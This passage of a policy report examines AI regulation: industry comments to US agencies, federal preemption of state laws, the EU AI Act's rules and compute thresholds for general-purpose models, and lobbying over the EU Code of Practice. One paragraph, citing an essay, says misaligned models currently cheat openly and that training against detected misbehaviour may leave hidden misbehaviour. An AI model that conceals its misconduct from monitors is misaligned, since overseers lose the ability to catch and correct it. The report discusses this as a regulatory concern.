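Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. After removing short submissions and copies from mass campaigns, they kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

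In their comments to regulators, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves either. A group of 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as firms, produced 55% of all the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

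The word "alone" matters because businesses can also lobby, testify to Congress and speak through the press. Comments may also have little effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They could not measure the effect of the AI comments because many of the requests have not led to a rule.

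Counting citations would also miss the withholding of information described in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, because a company that keeps its test results to itself has less to cite. The study therefore weakens the claim that industry overwhelms regulators with technical evidence, but it cannot show whether companies leave out facts that regulators need.

### Why a higher government might step in

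Lag and capture tend to produce late or weak rules, while preemption can remove a rule before anyone knows whether it is good. A new state law produces little evidence at first, because companies have to file their reports, officials have to read them and courts have to settle what the words mean. If the federal government displaces the law during that time, other states learn little from it. This loss matters because Congress has passed no general AI law, and Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* describes states as the "early experimenters".

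Defenders of preemption regard it as federalism working normally. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, and the market for AI is national. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California may also affect people in Texas, who had no vote on it. Members of Congress, by contrast, answer to voters in every state. A start-up with users in a dozen states can also face a dozen sets of obligations, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups.

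Opponents think this patchwork is smaller than it sounds, since few state bills impose substantial regulation. They can also argue that states can coordinate on their own. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set.

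Whether preemption is a failure depends largely on what replaces the state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling with strong federal duties may protect the public better than the laws it displaces. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, warns that the bill does not tie its preemption of state law to its new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the ban on state rules would remain in force. The essay says one added sentence would prevent this.

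The federal campaign against state AI laws has not deterred state legislators, who are introducing more AI bills than ever, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. However, Engine finds that they have shifted from broad laws covering many sectors toward narrower ones on particular products. They may have learned that narrow laws work better, or they may have avoided the kind of law most likely to provoke Washington or the industry.

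### Whether there will be time to learn

These complaints reflect a deeper disagreement about whether governments can rely on accidents to learn how to regulate AI. In most of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of successful regulation, such as steamboats and mines, governments learned from disasters. People who fear an AI catastrophe reply that the first serious failure might be too large to recover from, so institutions would have to succeed before it happened.

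Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is the same every year, p, until good rules take effect, and that governments need n years to produce them. Then:

chance of catastrophe before the rules arrive = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Congress took 14 years to strengthen its steamboat law. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1%, a delay that long would carry a 13% chance of catastrophe, which almost nobody would accept. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, the chance would be about 0.14%, and many people might prefer to wait for better evidence. Whether the same delay is acceptable therefore depends on the yearly risk. Studying governments can help estimate how long they will take to act, but it cannot settle the dispute about that risk.

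Learning from accidents also requires that people notice them. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that today's misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, are easy to catch because they cheat openly. Developers can train a model only against the misbehaviour they detect, and this tends to leave the misbehaviour that is harder to see. If so, the warnings that reassure Kapoor and Narayanan could become rarer as models improve. Better monitoring might offset this, but a government that waits for clearer evidence may not get it.

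Acting before the evidence arrives also carries risks. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* observes that rules for future technology impose burdens early and deliver benefits late. Its example is warnings that AI would help people make dangerous pathogens. Some officials came to think the danger was more urgent than it was. When later evidence pointed to limited risks from the AI of the time, the advocates who had stressed the danger lost credibility, which can make governments slower to respond to later warnings that are justified.

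Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled by writers who believe that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and who want targeted regulation, but oppose actual bills aimed at that risk. A flawed law now may be better than a good one several years later if there is little time, though rejecting it does much less harm if there is plenty.

### What would count as evidence

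*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* notes that there is no agreed standard for adequate AI regulation. This makes it hard to test claims that the gap between AI and its rules is widening. Single events are also ambiguous. When legislators weaken a bill after companies object, for example, it helps to know who asked for the change, what reasons they gave, and whether the missing provision would have made a difference in a later incident.

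| Observation | Favours | Could also fit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials update a threshold or code before new models make it obsolete | Adaptation | Capture, if the update mainly lightens companies' duties |
| A government uses or strengthens its law soon after an incident | Adaptation | Lag, if the same law could have prevented the incident by applying earlier |
| Other states copy a law | Adaptation | Capture, if large firms promoted a version that suits them |
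| A rule takes effect after developers have moved on to a different kind of system | Lag | Capture, if companies sought the delay |
| A bill stays in committee without a vote | **Fits several** | Lag, if legislators lack time or expertise; capture, if companies had it held back; neither, since most bills on any subject fail |
| Legislators weaken a bill after companies object | **Fits several** | Capture, if the public lost a useful protection; adaptation, if the provision was unworkable; fear of preemption, if sponsors were trying to avoid a federal override |
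| Large developers welcome a duty that small rivals cannot afford | Capture | Adaptation, if the gain in safety justifies the cost |
| The federal government displaces a state law before anyone has enforced it, and creates no equivalent duty | Preemption as a failure | Capture, if companies sought the change to escape the duty |
| A federal law replaces state laws with equal or stronger duties | Adaptation | Preemption in the legal sense, working as its defenders intend |

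## Speed: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. A program that helps police judge whether someone will reoffend would count as *high-risk*, with duties to manage risks and check data quality. Most systems outside the listed uses would carry few duties or none. This left no obvious place for a model with many uses. Emborg observed in Verfassungsblog that the drafters had not anticipated large language models like ChatGPT. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, an earlier large language model, to other developers in June 2020, but the general public had barely used the technology.

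When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still working on the AI Act, so they could add a chapter on general-purpose models instead of waiting for a new proposal. They reached a deal in December 2023, after a late dispute over the most advanced models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

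Companies then had time to prepare. The new chapter applied from 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The article on fines and the Commission's powers to investigate had no early date, so they followed the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. During that year, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all of it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

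### What providers must do

The duties fall on *providers*, meaning companies, wherever they are based, that develop a model or have it developed and put it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which few modifications do.

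Every provider has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

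Providers of free and open-source models need not produce the two sets of documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies should know in advance because training takes so much planning, according to the Act's preamble as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

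A model that meets the threshold is only presumed to belong in the class, and its provider can argue that it is not dangerous enough. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

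Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, apply however a model is built. Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", so the standard can rise without another vote as testing improves. The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail, and a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

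### What the Commission can do

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office can request documents and information, stating its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. It can also have independent experts evaluate a model, and it can demand access to the model, including source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If a provider breaks the rules or an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall the model.

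The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must hear it and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access, which makes it riskier for them to withhold unflattering facts about their models.

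These powers are of little use if officials do not know which models to examine. As enforcement began, the Commission announced that its 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting. The Commission also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

### What officials can change without a new law

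In 2023 Emborg proposed that the EU keep up with AI by giving the Commission broad powers to amend the Act and by creating a strong central AI Office. The final law has versions of both. The Commission can issue *delegated acts*, which change less essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do this when the compute threshold needs to change to reflect the state of the art. It may also update the lists of what providers must document.

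Parliament and the Council keep control over this power. Under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a delegated act on these matters takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months or revoke the power. If both approve early, the act can take effect sooner.

Other numbers are easier to change. The 10^23 FLOP criterion and the one-third rule for modified models come from guidelines that the Commission wrote and can revise. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties, the maximum fines and the definition of a general-purpose model are in the body of the Act, so Parliament and the Council must vote to change them.

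The Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission had not changed this number in almost two years, although it was the one that technical progress was most likely to make outdated.

### From ChatGPT to enforceable rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 44 months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Negotiators took 12 of those months to reach a deal, and final drafting and adoption took another 8. Legislators chose to make the remaining 24 months, more than half of the total, a waiting period so that companies and officials could prepare. The Act allowed one year before the duties applied and another before the Commission could enforce them.

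METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has one measure of how much the technology improved in the meantime. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *task horizon*.

| Legal step | Months after ChatGPT | METR's 50% horizon for a model released or tested earlier or in the same month |
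|---|---|---|
| Political deal, December 2023 | 12 | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) |
| Duties apply, August 2025 | 32 | 214 minutes (GPT-5, released August 2025) |
| Enforcement begins, August 2026 | 44 | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the horizon grew about 61-fold, or nearly six doublings in 29 months:

log2(214 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 5.9

These figures are rough. METR published the values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, then corrected its method in March, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's value fell by 20%, growth would still be almost 50-fold. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last value is only a lower bound. A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that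 it can safely work alone for two days. Nor does the horizon measure how dangerous a model is.

Even so, the horizons give some idea of how much AI can advance during the waiting periods. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using METR's stricter 80% horizon. At that rate, horizons would grow eightfold during a year's delay. They would grow by about 70% in the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act.

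Forty-four months is quick compared with the 14 years Congress took to regulate steamboats. The EU's duties are also general enough to apply to models with time horizons of a few minutes or 16 hours, so rapid progress did not make them obsolete before they took effect. The year without enforcement was the bigger problem, because companies released several generations of models while the Commission had no power to demand access to any of them or have one recalled.

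### How a fixed threshold ages

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest training run uses exactly 10^25 FLOP in some starting year, and growth continues at that pace, a fixed threshold soon falls far behind:

| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Threshold as a share of that run |
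|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 0.8% |

A developer whose training runs are a hundredth as large as the leader's, but grow at the same rate, would cross the threshold in just under three years. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the models above it as the work of "a handful of companies", but noted that this might change. As more firms cross the threshold, the AI Office has to divide its attention among models that may be far from the frontier.

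The Act still presumes that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is among the most advanced models, although better ones have since overtaken it. The presumption is based on training compute. Meta reported that the model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, the deadline for full compliance falls three years after its release. Meta could ask the Commission to exempt it, but reviewing the request would take officials' time away from newer models.

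The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the same rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the threshold compute. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then available. A model like R1 would escape the extra duties unless the Commission designated it. The threshold also counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use to work through an answer.

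These problems call for opposite corrections. The Commission would have to raise the threshold about fivefold every year to keep it close to the frontier, but lower it to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model as capable as the original 10^25 FLOP one would need only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

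The right correction depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is ahead of other models or because it has reached a certain level of ability. The Act mostly takes the first view, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission's 2024 explanation adds that the set of covered models may change as society adapts to more advanced ones, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a rival builds a better one, unless defences have improved.

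The unchanged threshold is therefore weaker evidence of lag than it first appears. A low threshold is unlikely to miss the largest training runs, and the Commission can exempt weaker models above the threshold and designate efficient ones below it. But it must do this one model at a time, which works only if the AI Office has enough staff to keep up.

### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament voted on its changes on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

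Those rules were the main ones delayed. For AI in listed uses such as law enforcement, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market also received four more months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content.

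Legislators did not change the dates when the duties for general-purpose models take effect and their enforcement begins. They did remove the Commission's power to give codes of practice formal legal approval. The Commission instead publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Legislators also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the office can inspect business premises and order companies to keep documents.

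The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexualised fake images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X under another law, after such images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators had passed the ban by July and, as with the American chatbot laws, moved quickly once the harm was visible.

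### Is the Act too heavy to adjust?

Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein, three scholars of public policy, think the EU has built a "rigidity trap". A University of Exeter press release, *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* (2026), summarises their study. They argue that the EU tried to foresee AI's risks and wrote such a comprehensive law that it is now easier to repeal parts of it than to adjust them to new evidence. American states, partly by accident, have regulated particular harms as they appeared and can copy what works from one another. The press release overstates the EU's retreat when it says a 2026 law has "replaced" the AI Act, which remains in force as amended.

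The critics' argument fits the high-risk rules well. Legislators wrote detailed duties that depended on standards and authorities that did not yet exist, then had to postpone those duties at the last moment. The European Commission presents the Act's staged start as a way to learn from experience, and the Omnibus as a response to problems raised by companies and others. But the delay counts as learning only if the rules work better when they apply. If the standards are late again in 2027, the critics' argument will look much stronger.

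The general-purpose rules are harder for the critics to fault. The Act's first draft had no chapter on these models, but legislators agreed on one about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the Omnibus left its dates unchanged. The chapter is also less detailed than the high-risk rules and leaves much to a code and guidelines that officials can revise. Legislators were able to add it during the negotiations partly because ChatGPT appeared before the Act passed. If it had appeared later, the EU would have had to amend a finished law. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, but it mainly postponed duties, and adding new ones would probably have met more resistance.

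US states compare less well with the EU when the danger is new. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein find the states' rules more concrete and enforceable on deepfakes, election integrity, content labelling and individual rights, where lawmakers had examples of harm to work from. The EU's duty to assess systemic risks, by contrast, applies before a disaster happens, though nobody yet knows how well companies will carry it out.

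The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is a more serious sign of rigidity. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which may leave out the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks that arise during development, and the Commission's guidelines count an internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. Neither provision is likely to cover a prototype in a test. Because the exclusion is in the Act itself, changing the compute threshold or the Code of Practice could not settle whether such models are covered. If the Court of Justice reads the exclusion broadly, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law again to include them.

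## Industry influence on the EU rules

AI companies had two main chances to soften the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The first came in November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, and the second came while experts drafted the Code of Practice, from September 2024 to July 2025. Drafts survive from both, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what the EU adopted.

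### The joint paper of November 2023

In October 2023 negotiators seemed close to agreement. Parliament had voted in June for duties on all *foundation models*, then the usual name for what the Act calls general-purpose models. Several governments found this too broad, and the Commission suggested two tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 5 November Spain, which was chairing the Council, presented a draft along these lines, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It would have required every provider to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations.

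Four days later, at a technical meeting of the Council, Germany, France and Italy turned against any such rules, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the talks two hours early. The three governments then circulated their own proposal, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a *model card*, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails.

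France and Germany each had a domestic company that stood to gain from weaker rules. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the heads of Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany had spoken publicly against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an owner and adviser of Mistral and sat with its chief executive on a committee that advised the French government on AI. He had warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared at the press conference where Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding. France itself had proposed rules for foundation models in May 2022, before Mistral existed.

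Larger firms wanted much the same thing. About seven weeks before the joint paper, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, led 15 industry groups in asking negotiators to regulate high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry.

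The evidence shows that companies had access and that governments shared their aims. The companies may not have changed ministers' minds, though, because both governments were already spending heavily to build an AI industry. The two-tier plan would have burdened mainly American firms, but The Decoder reports that the three governments worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big ones had to follow a code. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", presumably meaning rules that only American giants could afford to follow.

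The deal of December 2023 gave the three governments little of what they had asked for:

| Joint paper | AI Act |
|---|---|
| The same approach for all foundation models | Two tiers, with stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Model cards as the mandatory element | Documentation for most providers, plus a copyright policy and a summary of training content for all |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | Legal duties, with a code as one way to comply |
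| No penalties at first; possible later after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, enforceable a year after the duties begin |
| A governance body that could check model cards | An AI Office that can demand information and evaluate models |

Even the Commission had wavered, proposing a compromise on 19 November that would have added only a non-binding code for the most powerful models, according to TIME. Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions in the proposal. The binding duties came back because Parliament also had to approve the law. Axel Voss, a conservative German member, called the joint paper unacceptable. In the Council, France, Germany and Italy represented almost half of the EU's population, but they could not block the law alone because that takes at least four countries.

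The pressure may still have had some effect. The Spanish draft included audits for the most powerful models, whereas the Act requires companies to evaluate their own models but not to bring in outsiders. The year without enforcement also resembles the paper's request for no penalties at first, although EU laws often start in stages.

Corporate Europe Observatory judges the outcome more harshly, saying that the December negotiations "severely watered down" most binding obligations and left protections for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code. That is a fair description of the change from Parliament's June 2023 text. But Parliament had already given up uniform rules for all foundation models in October, before the joint paper appeared, so the paper cannot have caused that retreat.

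### Who had access to the drafters

The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but leaves most of the method to the Code of Practice, so companies had good reason to care about the Code's details. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the selection criteria included having no financial interests. About a thousand people and organisations took part. They sent 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

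Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, appeared in April 2025, after the third draft. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so they were unlikely to conclude that the process had been fair. However, they drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers, and many of their claims are specific enough to check.

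They found that companies developing large models attended special workshops with the experts. The reported invitation list included fifteen American firms, nearly half of the total. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

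Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels. The Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), contradicts this. It offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states, but mentioned only a plan to hold some for civil society.

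There were reasons to treat the companies differently, since they would have to carry out the Code and knew things about testing large models that few outsiders did. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Withholding the minutes is harder to justify, because participants cannot answer arguments they have not seen.

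The investigators also looked at the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultancies mostly organised meetings and collected questions, though they also reviewed or summarised comments that fed into the drafting. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups planned a formal complaint to the European Ombudswoman.

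Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. It is an opinion article, but Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official.

### What changed between drafts

| Measure | Earlier text | Later text | Direction |
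|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: a systemic risk that companies must assess | Third draft: one of several other risks "for potential consideration" | Weaker |
| Risks to fundamental rights in general | Third draft: companies assess them only if reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities | Final Code: companies must consider them when listing possible systemic risks | Partly restored |
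| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Earlier drafts: due diligence | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to obtain information | Weaker |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Earlier drafts: prohibited | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Weaker |
| Performance indicators | Under consideration in earlier drafting | Third draft: none, but sharper reporting commitments | Unclear |
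| Evaluation by outsiders | AI Act: not required | Final Code: required, with two exceptions | Stronger than the Act |

The discrimination clause is the strongest evidence of influence. Google and Microsoft asked for the change in identical wording in their lobbying papers, and the next draft contained it. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but the drafters could have had good reasons to agree with them.

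One reason the drafters' side gave was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in the models they are built on. A hiring tool can be biased without using a frontier model, and the Act defines systemic risk to include only dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties other companies have.

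It was harder for companies to argue that the duty was unworkable, because a 2023 joint paper by France, Germany and Italy had listed studies of bias among the things developers already published. A bias study is narrower than an assessment of discrimination across society, but it would have been a start. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on how one reads the Act. Companies thought the drafts went too far, and Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (April 2025) likewise argued that the Code threatened to undermine the Act.

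On copyright, Google and Microsoft complained that the earlier drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making developers show they had broken no law. The European Writers Council answered that writers cannot prove a company used their books unless the company discloses its training data. Both claims are hard to prove, and the third draft left the burden mostly with authors. A source at a non-profit told the investigators that companies had also pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than on copyright.

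Consultation is supposed to remove bad rules, so a weaker text after lobbying does not prove capture. If the experts had published the workshop minutes and a reason for each major change, outsiders could check whether the drafters tested the companies' claims or simply accepted them. It would also help to know whether engineers and lawyers with no stake in the outcome asked for the same changes. A deleted duty was probably workable if companies carry it out elsewhere without difficulty, and the public probably lost something if the EU later has to restore a deleted protection after people have been harmed.

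The sexualised images made with xAI's Grok show how hard that last test can be to apply. The final Code lists non-consensual intimate images among the examples companies must consider when drawing up their list of risks, and xAI had signed that chapter before the images spread in early 2026. Someone who thinks the Code is too weak could say that a firm duty would have prevented them, but the EU's response, a ban on AI systems that produce such images, could also be used to argue that model rules are the wrong tool.

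### The final safety chapter

The safety and security chapter of July 2025 contains ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces them online in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the experts who wrote them. Companies must always assess the four systemic risks on the Commission's list, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks.

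For each of these, a company defines measurable levels of capability and estimates when its models will pass the highest level they have reached. Before releasing a model, it tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they are not, it must fix the problem before going ahead, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. The company sends the AI Office a report before release. It also reports serious incidents, within 15 days if, for example, a model has seriously harmed someone's health.

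The rules still require external evaluation, despite the industry's objections. Outside experts must test a model before release unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could become a loophole, because a public call for applicants that stays open for 20 working days counts as an adequate search. A company that finds nobody may still release the model if it allows for the extra uncertainty. After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, companies cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

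The biggest concession lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must justify that decision to the AI Office, which needs staff who can recognise a poor justification. The experts recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit, but Soares reports that it had 38 in July 2026. The public will be able to check even less, since companies need to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

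The experts nevertheless called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They are not neutral about their own work, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two firms that had opposed binding rules in 2023. TechInformed found no Chinese developers on this first list. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic.

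xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta signed nothing. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025). It is tempting to take Meta's refusal as a sign that the final text remained demanding, but Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the company had announced it in February, months before that text existed.

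The signatures are also ambiguous evidence. Companies may have signed because the Code was reasonable, because it asked little of them, or because signing was easier than proving compliance another way. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had begun to judge the Code's success by whether big technology companies signed it, which let those companies press for changes by threatening not to sign. They also point out that the Commission could have given the Code general legal force without any signatures. The Omnibus of 2026 removed that option, so companies may have more leverage when the Code is next revised.

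### Pressure from Washington

The US government took the companies' side. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. That month, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology firms. In April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the Code was too burdensome and urged it to pause implementing the Act. The Commission confirmed receiving a letter opposing the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that when companies signed in August, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to do so.

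The April letter had little visible effect on the text. Most of the known concessions were already in the third draft, which came out in March. The final version restored some of the attention to fundamental rights and required outside evaluation. It appeared two months late, but the Act's duties began on schedule in August.

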